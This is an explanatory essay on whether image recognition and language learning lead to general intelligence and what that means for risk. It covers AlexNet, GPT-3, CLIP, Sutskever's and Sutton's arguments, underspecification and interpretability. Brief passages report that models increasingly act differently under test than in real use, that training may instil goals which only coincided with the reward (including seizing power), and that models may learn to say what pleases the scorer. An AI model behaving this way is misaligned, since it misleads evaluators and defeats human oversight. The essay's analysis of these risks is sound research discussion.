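# Does learning to recognise objects and use language lead to general intelligence, and what would that mean for risk?

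## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that could learn and perform the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. The AI systems of 2026 grew out of much narrower neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, which researchers trained either to name the object in a photograph or to guess the next word of a text. Some researchers think that developing this approach further will produce general intelligence. Others think that it will fall short, or that it will produce something powerful without anyone knowing how.

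The disagreement matters for risk because watching how a system behaves may not be enough to judge it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The risk then depends heavily on what the networks have learned internally. If a network has formed roughly the concepts that people have, people have some chance of inspecting and correcting it. If it relies on thousands of unconnected shortcuts, it may behave well until conditions change and then fail in unforeseen ways.

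### A photograph and a sentence

Take a photograph of a dog and the sentence "the dog chased the ball", and follow each through a network of the appropriate kind.

AlexNet is one example of a network that classifies photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues at the University of Toronto entered it in an image-recognition contest in 2012 and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Eight layers transform those numbers in turn. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, sums the products, sets any negative sum to zero and passes the results on. AlexNet has about 60 million weights. Its output is 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in the contest, which add up to 1.

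The training signal is a label that a human worker attached to the photograph, simplified here to "dog". An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly, so "dog" gets about 0.001. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that figure, about 6.9. If "dog" got 0.8, the penalty would be about 0.2. For every weight, an algorithm called backpropagation works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. Krizhevsky's team went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times in batches of 128, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch, for a total of more than 800,000 adjustments.

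The layer just before the output holds 4,096 numbers. These are the network's *representation* of the photograph, the pattern inside the network that stands for the input. We can treat this list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and check which inputs lie close together. When Krizhevsky's team did this, the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph were photographs of other dogs in various poses, although the pictures were generally not close when compared pixel by pixel.

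Processing the sentence takes a different kind of model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of 12,288 numbers. It then revises these lists in 96 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for the tokens before it, so the numbers for "ball" can reflect the toy a dog chased rather than a dance. The model learns by predicting the next token in existing text. After "the dog chased the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent adjusts the model's 175 billion weights to reduce this penalty over 300 billion tokens.

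Learning to predict words requires no human labelling, and a single sentence supplies a new test at almost every word. A label conveys little by comparison. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) point out that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits on average, which is about 10 bits a photograph for AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They also explain why it is useful to store words as lists of numbers. If "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have very similar lists, they have very similar effects on everything computed from them, so what the network learns about one day carries over to the other.

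*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns by predicting text or matching images, before developers tune it for particular tasks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, say that a language model acquires knowledge of language and of the world in this stage, all from predicting tokens. Afterwards developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system gives an answer or takes an action, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and computer code, a program can score an answer by checking whether it is right. A score, like a label, carries only a few bits of information, so learning from scores alone takes very many trials.

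The photograph and the sentence are represented in two separate spaces, one with 4,096 dimensions and one with 12,288. Neither training run connected the picture of a dog with the word "dog".

### Having the concept of a dog

The 2017 essay *strong ai isn't here yet* doubted that deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) would reach general intelligence without a conceptual breakthrough. It distinguishes percepts from concepts. A *percept* is a cluster of inputs that look alike by some measure. A *concept* still picks out the same things when the form of the data changes. This distinction helps in asking whether the cluster of dogs in AlexNet's last hidden layer is the concept of a dog. In the essay's example, a program takes images of 64 by 64 pixels as its basic data and has somehow sorted them into men and everything else. If the images change to 128 by 128 pixels, a rule written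 in terms of the old pixels doesn't apply, so the program can't use it to pick out the men.

By that standard, AlexNet's category of dogs falls somewhere in between. It is more than a cluster of similar pixels, since the pixels vary so much from one dog photograph to another. A textbook chapter, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, suggests how the network does this. The lowest layers act as simple image filters, higher layers might combine these to represent eyes and noses, and still higher layers might represent whole dogs. But AlexNet accepts only photographs of one fixed size, so it cannot take the sentence as input.

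One common way to measure how far a network has moved from percepts towards concepts is to use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers to test whether a concept can be read from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they take a reading at each layer without influencing the network. The classifier can only weight the numbers and add them up, so if it can tell dogs from cats, the layer holds the distinction in an easily usable form.

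On ResNet-50, a later image network, the probes' error rate fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 in the last block of layers. The input figure exaggerates the contrast because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over the whole picture. At the input, this leaves three numbers, roughly the photograph's average colour, which aren't enough to identify an object. Comparing blocks of equal width is fairer, and the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels.

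The later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, since no new information enters, but they hold it in a more convenient form. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe can read.

A system that can recognise a dog still needs a *world model* to predict what the dog will do if somebody throws a ball. A world model is an internal model that predicts how the world changes, including in response to actions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of a small-scale model of reality on which an organism could try out alternatives before acting. People use theirs when they avoid stepping in front of a train, because they can predict the result without trying it. Researchers disagree about what a world model must contain, whether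 a machine should learn it or start with it, and how to tell whether a machine has one. The most explicit kind, the structural causal model, uses equations to specify what causes what.

### How much "general" demands

Definitions of general intelligence vary widely in how much they require. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more modest standard and gives a way to check it. The system must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted abilities. These come from the theory behind human intelligence tests and include mathematics, reasoning on the spot, vision and the storage of new memories. The definition deliberately excludes physical skill and does not require the combined expertise of every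 specialist.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because, it argues, human cognition isn't general. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a different gap in the ten-ability test, which doesn't settle whether a system that performs only when prompted should count as generally intelligent.

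The choice can decide the answer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Bubeck and colleagues saw a form of general intelligence in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, because it solved novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model 27% on their measure of general intelligence. The two groups could reach these different verdicts even if they agreed completely about what GPT-4 could do.

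### From labelled photographs to systems that act

Before 2012, most computer-vision researchers believed that people had to design vision systems by hand. Krizhevsky's team recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In the 2012 contest, the team's Toronto entry left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger collection, but even a single network had an error rate of only 18.2%. Backpropagation was already decades old. According to the team, the networks of the 1980s had needed far more labelled data and computing power.

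Language models also improved with scale. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few dozen examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, whereas earlier models were usually retrained for each task. It did poorly on some tasks, but it was far more flexible than an image classifier with a fixed list of 1,000 answers.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then combined pictures and language in a system called CLIP, trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One network represents each image as a direction in a shared space, and another does the same for each text. Each round of training uses 32,768 images and their captions, which gives about a billion possible pairings. Training adjusts the weights so that an image and its own caption point in nearly the same direction, while mismatched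 pairs do not. CLIP compares two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler method that ignored word order. Changing the simpler method to match whole captions to images made it a further four times more efficient.

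Training CLIP can place the photograph of the dog close to a sentence about a dog. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with the names of the candidate categories and picks the nearest. It was as accurate as the original ResNet-50 on the ImageNet test without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Many AI systems now take in pictures, text and sound, and some also take actions. Bengio and colleagues list models that control robots, such as PaLM-E and OpenVLA, and *agents* such as Claude Code, which pursue a user's goal by planning in steps and using tools like a web browser. They add that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation while a system works on a problem. AI development therefore now involves much besides learning to recognise objects and predict text, which complicates any claim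 that those two kinds of learning produced these systems' abilities.

### Four questions that get run together

People arguing about this history easily mix up four questions: whether learning to recognise objects and use language is enough for general intelligence, whether anyone understands why this learning works, whether the resulting system models cause and effect, and whether it is safe.

The 2017 essay argued that networks were insufficient because nobody could say how concepts work at the level of an algorithm, so a network was unlikely to acquire them by accident. It compared this to drug screening, where bigger programmes have not reliably produced more drugs. It acknowledged that image networks had succeeded, but argued that their designers understood something about vision. This is partly right, since AlexNet's design assumes that nearby pixels depend on one another. But the reviewers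 who rejected LeCun's paper also wanted insight first, and networks of the kind they turned down later succeeded. Understanding may therefore help a great deal without being necessary.

Modelling causes is also distinct from being general. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, had an explicit model of blocks on a table and could answer whether a pyramid can support a block, but it was nowhere near general. In the interpretation Quanta Magazine favours, today's language models can do a lot with disconnected rules of thumb.

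Safety is a separate question from capability and understanding. A system that is general, well understood and equipped with an excellent causal model could still do great harm if someone used it for that purpose, while a poorly understood system that can do very little may be harmless. Quanta Magazine reports that LeCun, Hassabis and Bengio all consider world models essential for AI that is "truly smart, scientific and safe". The claim that world models are essential for smart AI needs different evidence from the claim that they are essential for safe AI.

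There are three main positions in this debate. The first is that bigger and better networks of roughly the present kind, trained on images and language, will reach general intelligence. The second is that such training produces growing capabilities that nobody can explain, and that this lack of explanation is itself a danger. The third is that a machine needs an explicit model to reason about causes. *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models*, published in The Gradient, takes a view close to the third.

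These views answer different questions, so one person can hold more than one of them. Someone can expect present methods to succeed and also be alarmed that nobody knows why they do. In a passage that Gary Marcus quotes in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Bengio wants to build on deep learning to make machines that reason and learn causality.

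## The case that recognising objects and learning language lead to general intelligence

Researchers who expect networks of roughly the present kind to reach general intelligence rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Several of them have supplied parts of it, and the parts fit together like this:

1. Learning to recognise things produces categories. A network that has to name what is in a million photographs ends up grouping them by what they show.
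2. Language names those categories and relates them to one another. Text connects dogs with balls, owners and vets, and also with loyalty, which no photograph shows directly.
3. Predicting data well rewards a network for modelling whatever produced the data. People write text about the world, so a good enough predictor of text has to model people and the world.
4. One learning method, gradient descent on a large network, works for both pictures and text. With more data and computing it should extend to other abilities, until none that people have is missing.

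The argument depends most on its last step. Someone could accept every earlier step and still expect a knowledgeable system with large gaps, because a method that succeeds with categories, names and prediction may not also produce abilities such as planning or learning on the job. The evidence for the last step is also the most indirect, consisting of an analogy with the brain and a pattern in the history of AI. The claims about categories and names are better supported.

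### Learning words from one child's video

CLIP, the system that matches images with captions, trained on 400 million pairs. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn to link names to categories from far less data. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which covers about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. The video yielded 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The researchers used CLIP's learning method, with video frames as the images and the words someone spoke at that moment as the captions, and built in no strong assumptions about what words can mean.

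Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word such as "ball" and four frames, from which it picked the frame whose direction lay closest to the word's. Over 22 concepts it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, not far behind CLIP's 66.7% on the same test. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. When they shuffled the training data so that the utterances no longer matched what the child was seeing, the score fell to 26.7%, which shows that the model had learned from the pairing of sight and speech.

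It did much worse when the pictures changed, scoring 34.7% on 64 kinds of object, each shown on a plain white background as in laboratory studies of infants. That is above chance, but it got more than half the trials right for only 16 of the 64, and CLIP scored 99.4% on the same test. If a concept has to work when the form of the data changes, the model had only partly learned its concepts. Some of its errors are easy to trace. For example, it linked the word "hand" to sand because adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand.

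Vong and colleagues showed that a fairly generic network can learn the names of many visible things without any built-in machinery for language. Their experiment doesn't show that children learn words this way. The model learned from still frames, which probably makes verbs and abstract words harder, and it went through the recordings many times, whereas a child experiences each moment once. It also learned from transcripts, in which the words were already separated. And because the child chose where to look and what to pick up, the model benefited from the child's curiosity without having any of its own.

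The evidence about relations between things is weaker. Concepts that the vision network represented similarly also tended to have similar word representations, but the correlation was only 0.37. That is far from the convergence described by the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that as networks improve, they converge on one shared representation of reality whatever data they learn from.

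### Why predicting words might require understanding

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, explained the link between prediction and understanding to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal. The task is to predict the next word, which is the criminal's name.

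A network can reduce its training penalty by following the plot. Suppose there are eight suspects. A network that has learned only that a name comes next might give each suspect a probability of 1/8, for a penalty of 3 bits. A network that has put the clues together might give the culprit a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.15 bits.

The penalty in bits is also the number of bits an ideal code based on the network's predictions would need to store that word. A network that predicts better can therefore compress better, and Sutskever claims that compressing data really well means extracting the hidden regularities that produced it. He calls text a projection of the world. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, he added that people write what they write because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so predicting their words well requires working those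 out too.

Sutskever gave Huang two pieces of evidence. OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and a single unit inside it came to track whether the review was favourable, although the network hadn't been trained to do that. Networks trained only on text can also identify red as more like orange than like blue. According to Sutskever, visual information leaks slowly into text, and with enough text a network can collect a lot of it.

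The incentive he describes is real but weaker than the detective example suggests. The culprit's name is one word in a book of perhaps 100,000, and predicting it correctly reduces the total penalty by less than 3 bits. Grammar, style and stock phrases recur on every page, so learning them reduces the penalty far more. There are also easier ways to get the name, such as having memorised the book or knowing that the culprit in such novels is seldom the obvious suspect. The argument is most convincing for a predictor that has already learned all the easier patterns, but it doesn't establish how close any actual network is to that point.

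Patel also worried that a system that learns to predict people can at best match them. Sutskever replied that if asked what a person with much greater insight would do, the system might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. This is speculative, since the data contain no such person to check the answer against. Sutskever expected the approach to go very far, but thought it quite likely that its exact 2023 form would not be the one to reach AGI.

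### One method for everything

Brains are the best evidence that a general learner is possible. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that evolution built in very little of what brains end up knowing. He opposed the "evolved modularity" view, associated with the psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs for recognising faces, choosing mates and so on. In Cannell's view, the genome supplies the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a small stock of simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest.

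Cannell argues partly from how much a genome can hold. Genes can specify every connection in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, but the human brain has around 100 trillion connections, far too many to specify individually. Instead, the genes specify modules and grow each one by repeating a simple pattern. Cannell also cites experiments on what those modules can learn. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The region developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though it worked less well than normal visual cortex. In 2011, Thaler and colleagues found that blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes process those echoes largely in the part of the cortex that normally handles vision.

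These findings suggest that much of the cortex is not fixed in advance for one sense. But in both, one sense takes over cortex normally used by another, which falls short of showing that the same tissue could learn planning or mathematics without special preparation. Cannell himself notes that the same regions appear in the same places and do the same jobs across people, which is awkward for his view.

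Extending the argument from brains to artificial networks also assumes that the two learn in similar enough ways. Cannell acknowledged that there was little consensus on how a brain could carry out anything like backpropagation. In *Inside OpenAI*, a Stanford eCorner talk from April 2023, Sutskever made the assumption openly. He suggested that biological neurons might not be so different from artificial ones, in which case a large network that guesses the next word well might not be so different from a person speaking.

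Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, presents historical evidence for general learning methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviews four fields in which researchers had tried to write human knowledge into their programs. In chess, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed edge and feature detectors.

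Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it will eventually overtake one that can't. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it tends to complicate a system in ways that stop it from using the extra computing. He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning, and let the system discover the contents of the mind itself. Sarah Constantin, who wrote the 2017 essay on percepts and concepts, reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

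Sutton's essay is a persuasive guide to choosing between two methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the winning method can improve without limit. All four fields had a clear measure of success, and a method can beat every rival in each of them and still fall well short of general intelligence. The winning methods also had some structure built in. Sutton grants that vision networks use convolution, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image.

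Many people nevertheless took *The Bitter Lesson* as a justification for training ever larger language models, but Sutton did not. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. He argued that it has no goal in the world, because predicting the next token changes nothing outside it, and that it doesn't adjust itself when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. He was unsure whether language models are even a case of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous computation but also build in huge amounts of human knowledge, and the internet contains only a limited amount of that. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another example of a knowledge-based approach that lost.

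Rich Sutton, who made the main historical argument for scaling, thinks it counts against the systems people now scale. He seems to overstate the difference between predicting words and predicting events. A laboratory report records what happened when someone heated a sample, so predicting the report sometimes requires predicting the world. His objection is stronger when it concerns action, because a network in pretraining never chooses which sample to heat and so cannot learn from the results of its own choices.

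### Adding a third part

A weaker version of the argument is consistent with much of this. It holds that perception and language are two parts of general intelligence, and that developers have to add a third, goal-directed agency, by other means. Goal-directed agency is the ability to choose actions over time to bring something about.

This is close to how Sutskever described ChatGPT to Huang. Pretraining supplies the knowledge, and later training, including reinforcement learning, specifies the behaviour. Cannell describes a similar division in the brain, where a reward system assigns value and a set of structures called the basal ganglia learns to control the general-purpose cortex. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours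 to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. This is one case recalled from memory, but if it is accurate, a person can keep a great deal of knowledge and language and still lose much of the capacity to act sensibly.

Patel argued to Sutton that learning language first is useful even if agency is what's missing, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. A network that has already learned from human text will get some answers right, and training can build on those, whereas a network with random weights might never produce a single correct proof. Long tasks remain slow to learn from, because the score arrives only at the end, perhaps after thousands of steps. Sutskever expects *value functions* to help by estimating partway through how well things are going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went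 wrong. He thinks they would speed up learning but not make anything new possible. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Bitter Lesson, an article about compute vs human* went further and suggested that existing networks might become general agents if only their training required it.

Sutton doesn't accept the weaker version either. He agrees that one could in principle start from human knowledge and then switch to learning from experience, but says that in practice researchers who start there become committed to that approach, and methods that scale better then overtake them. His view rests on a disagreement with Patel about how big the third part is. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language a thin layer on top. Patel answered that no squirrel has gone to the moon, and that people acquire complicated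 skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic largely by imitating their elders. If Patel is right, developers already have most of what separates people from other animals, whereas on Sutton's view they have been working on the thin layer.

The weaker version seems easier to defend because it doesn't require goals to emerge from prediction. But defending it means giving up the original claim that recognising objects and learning language are enough for general intelligence.

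### People need far less data

Sutskever estimates that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and he was already talking about trillions of words in 2023. In the November 2025 interview he said a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make some of the mistakes models make. To a critic this suggests that networks lack whatever makes people general, and that the extra data only hides this.

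One reply is that a count of words leaves out most of what a child takes in. Sutskever treats text and sight as partly interchangeable sources, because a network can learn about colour from text alone, though it needs far more text than a person who can see. Networks may also be getting more data than they need. Brenden Lake, senior author of the head-camera study, told Scientific American that today's models could make meaningful generalisations from less data. His own results partly support this. Sixty-one hours of footage was enough for the model to match many familiar objects with their names, but not for it to recognise most of them reliably in a new setting.

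Another reply is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Sutskever finds this plausible for sight, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but could probably recognise cars well enough at the age of five, using a visual system that evolution had shaped over hundreds of millions of years. This explanation doesn't work for mathematics or programming, which people also learn efficiently but which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. Sutskever infers that people may have a better way of learning. The appeal to evolution is also hard to reconcile with Cannell's argument, which depends on the genome supplying very little. Someone who uses both has to explain how the little that the genome supplies can greatly reduce the data people need.

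I think the best reply is that an inefficient learner may still acquire the ability if a thousand times more text exists and a developer can afford to use it. But general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks, and a new job or field of research may offer very few examples to learn from. So the objection somewhat weakens the claim that scale alone is enough, though it doesn't rule out any particular ability.

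Sutskever has moved in this direction himself. In 2023 he told Huang that he strongly believed bigger is better. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He takes human learning as proof that a more efficient method exists, but allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could make the method harder to reproduce.

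## The case that capability is growing without an understanding of why

If today's networks lack something important, researchers could work out what it is and build it, or they could keep training larger systems and hope that it appears. People who agree that nobody knows how concepts work disagree about whether the second approach can succeed. Sarah Constantin, in her 2017 essay, thought that networks were therefore unlikely to reach human-level intelligence without a conceptual breakthrough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, think that training can produce such intelligence before anyone understands it, and that this is the danger.

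### "All men are mortal"

Constantin's argument begins with logic. A simple logical system can join statements about particular people with "and", "or" and "not", as in "Socrates is mortal and Plato is mortal", but expressing "all men are mortal" takes predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". People reason with general claims of this kind, so Constantin thought a machine with human-level intelligence would have to as well.

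Learning from examples doesn't obviously supply general claims. Suppose a program has observed 999 men, all of them mortal. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting from past cases, gives a probability of 1,000/1,001 that the next man is mortal. But the probability that the next n men are all mortal is 1,000/(1,000 + n), which is one half for the next thousand men and about 0.001 for the next million. The rule therefore gives a very low probability to the claim that all men are mortal, even though it makes it almost certain that the next man is.

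Giving the general claim some initial probability would fix the arithmetic. The program would still need to know what a man is, which Constantin considers the real difficulty. Its data are pixels, so it has to decide which patterns are men and how many there are, and its answer has to hold when the camera changes. Constantin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that real objects rarely carry unique identifiers, so a system has to infer that they exist.

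She then argued that neural networks have the same problem, because they are simplified versions of Bayesian networks, which are explicit models of how probabilities depend on one another. If nobody knows how to handle "all men are mortal" in a Bayesian network, nobody knows how to do it in a neural network either. Anyone who expects present methods to succeed must therefore believe that neural networks will learn to represent objects through training alone. Constantin doubted this. She wrote that she had once thought she knew how concepts work, but had come to think she was only describing high-level percepts.

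This is a good account of what people knew how to program in 2017, but it is weaker as a prediction, because a large network may learn a procedure that nobody programmed. Constantin conceded part of this after a commenter pointed out that some algorithms with no guarantee of working in Bayesian networks generally do work in neural networks, which are simpler. Evolution also weakens her case, because it produced brains that form concepts without anyone understanding how they do it, although this took hundreds of millions of years.

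Yudkowsky and Soares also start from this lack of understanding. Developers make systems more capable largely by adding data and computing power, which needn't reveal how the systems work. Training rewards behaviour, so it can produce any internal mechanism that leads to that behaviour, including goals that merely coincided with the reward. Soares adds that laboratory tests can't fully settle which goals a system has, because a real opportunity to take power would be a situation it has never met before.

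The history of deep learning supports the claim that capability can arrive before understanding. The further claim that a system nobody understands would probably pursue something harmful needs separate evidence, because people who don't know what a network has learned can't conclude that it is dangerous. Its developers also can't rule out the danger by pointing to their design.

### What Constantin retracted

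Constantin later changed her mind, though not because of anything she had learned about networks. Her April 2023 post on why she didn't expect AI to kill everyone relied mostly on her doubt that current models were on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She withdrew that argument in *Rethinking AI*, which seems to date from 2024, judging by the investments it mentions. She now thinks the industry will probably create minds as fully intelligent as ours sooner or later.

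Her stated reasons concern money and ambition. She had thought robots trained with AI made no business sense, and then the robot company Figure AI raised $675 million. She had assumed a researcher who departed from the prevailing method would ruin their career, and then Richard Sutton co-founded a company to pursue AGI. She had also believed anyone insightful enough to get beyond blind scaling would see that building a superintelligence was a terrible idea, but she has since met capable people who want to build one. She concludes that when the reward for making the most powerful technology is huge, it doesn't matter much that most people are lazy or conventional, because the exceptions will get funding.

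All of this is compatible with the 2017 essay, in which she argued that general intelligence would require a breakthrough. She now expects somebody to fund the search for one. Her retraction is therefore poor evidence that concepts emerge from training alone, but it does suggest that a missing idea may delay general intelligence without preventing it.

Constantin still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it, so a language model trained only on digital data will not invent molecular nanotechnology. She would bet that no drug will reach clinical trials without some laboratory experiment before the animal tests, however good protein-prediction software becomes. She also thinks there is something special about pursuing goals that the models of the time lacked, though she doesn't claim to understand it. It may include awareness of one's own existence, and she thinks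 an AI would need it to robustly protect itself or gather resources.

### The procedure is visible and the result is not

People often say that nobody understands neural networks, but this runs together two things that researchers know to very different degrees. They know exactly how a network learns. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule, and a developer can inspect all four. The basic learning rule, gradient descent, fits on one line:

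θ(next) = θ(now) − η∇L(θ(now))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the training penalty, ∇L for how steeply the penalty rises with each weight, and η for the size of the step. A researcher could record each of the roughly 800,000 adjustments made in training AlexNet and replay the whole run. Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden". They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since billions of weights interact with one another and with data that nobody has found a simple way to describe.

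People mostly don't know what the weights have come to do. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen similarly points out that a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, yet people struggle to predict its behaviour because it nests so many nonlinear functions inside one another. Someone who has all the weights can run the network to get its answer to any input, but they usually can't say beforehand which inputs it will get wrong, and they can't look up "dog" in the weights as a programmer would look up a variable. Nguyen notes that AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems and still assert that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. No one would expect that particular mistake from knowing the learning rule.

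### Equal scores, different networks

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that a network's inner workings matter even if it passes every test, because two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways. The networks then behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

Suppose two networks are trained on photographs in which every dog stands on grass and every cat sits indoors. One learns the shapes of the animals and the other learns to detect grass. Both label every training photograph correctly, and both pass a test on more photographs of the same kind. But when shown a dog on a sofa, the first network labels it "dog" and the second labels it "cat". This is called *underspecification*, because the data don't determine a unique solution. A tester could easily think of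 trying a dog on a sofa, but nobody can list all the situations a general-purpose system will meet.

More training data might seem to solve the problem by favouring the accurate solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, to explain why it may not. The theory assigns each candidate solution a cost of roughly

nL + λ log n

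where n is the number of training examples, L is now the average penalty per example, and λ measures the solution's complexity. The solution with the lower cost is the more probable one. Suppose an accurate but complicated solution has a λ of 100, while a cruder one has a λ of 50 and an average penalty that is higher by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the crude solution loses 100 points on accuracy but gains about 460 on simplicity, so it wins. With 100,000 examples it loses 1,000 and gains about 576, and the accurate one wins. If both are equally accurate, the simpler one wins at any size.

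A model may learn a simple solution, such as "say what pleases the person giving the score", instead of the more complicated one its developers intended. Popular methods of making models behave well, such as training on human preferences, change the data or the scores, so they only indirectly influence which solution the model learns.

The mathematics applies to an idealised learner that considers all possible settings of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. Researchers have found the theory a useful guide to real training, but it doesn't predict how often large models settle on a crude solution or how much harm that does. The more basic point about underspecification doesn't depend on this theory. A test score is evidence about inputs like those in the test, and predicting how a model will behave on other inputs requires knowing something about how it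 works.

### Reading words inside a language model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what that mechanism is. One of the most ambitious attempts so far is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which looked for words that a model is in a position to say but hasn't said. Anthropic published the work in July 2026 and explained it for general readers in *A global workspace in language models*. The experiments used its own Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

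The researchers picked a layer partway through the model and calculated how a tiny change to each number in a token's list would alter the numbers in the final layer, for that token and later ones. These slopes form a large table called a Jacobian. They averaged this table over 1,000 passages of text, because the slopes from a single passage would reflect how the model uses a word there as well as its general tendency to output it. Multiplying the averaged table by the weights that turn the final layer into word scores gives one direction for every word in the vocabulary. Moving the model's numbers in the direction for "spider" makes it more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later.

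Together these directions form the *J-space*. There are more words than dimensions, so combinations of enough directions could describe almost anything. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only combinations of a few directions as part of it, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. To read a layer, they rank the words by how strongly the model's numbers at that layer point in each word's direction.

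Researchers gave a language model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" ranked highly in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

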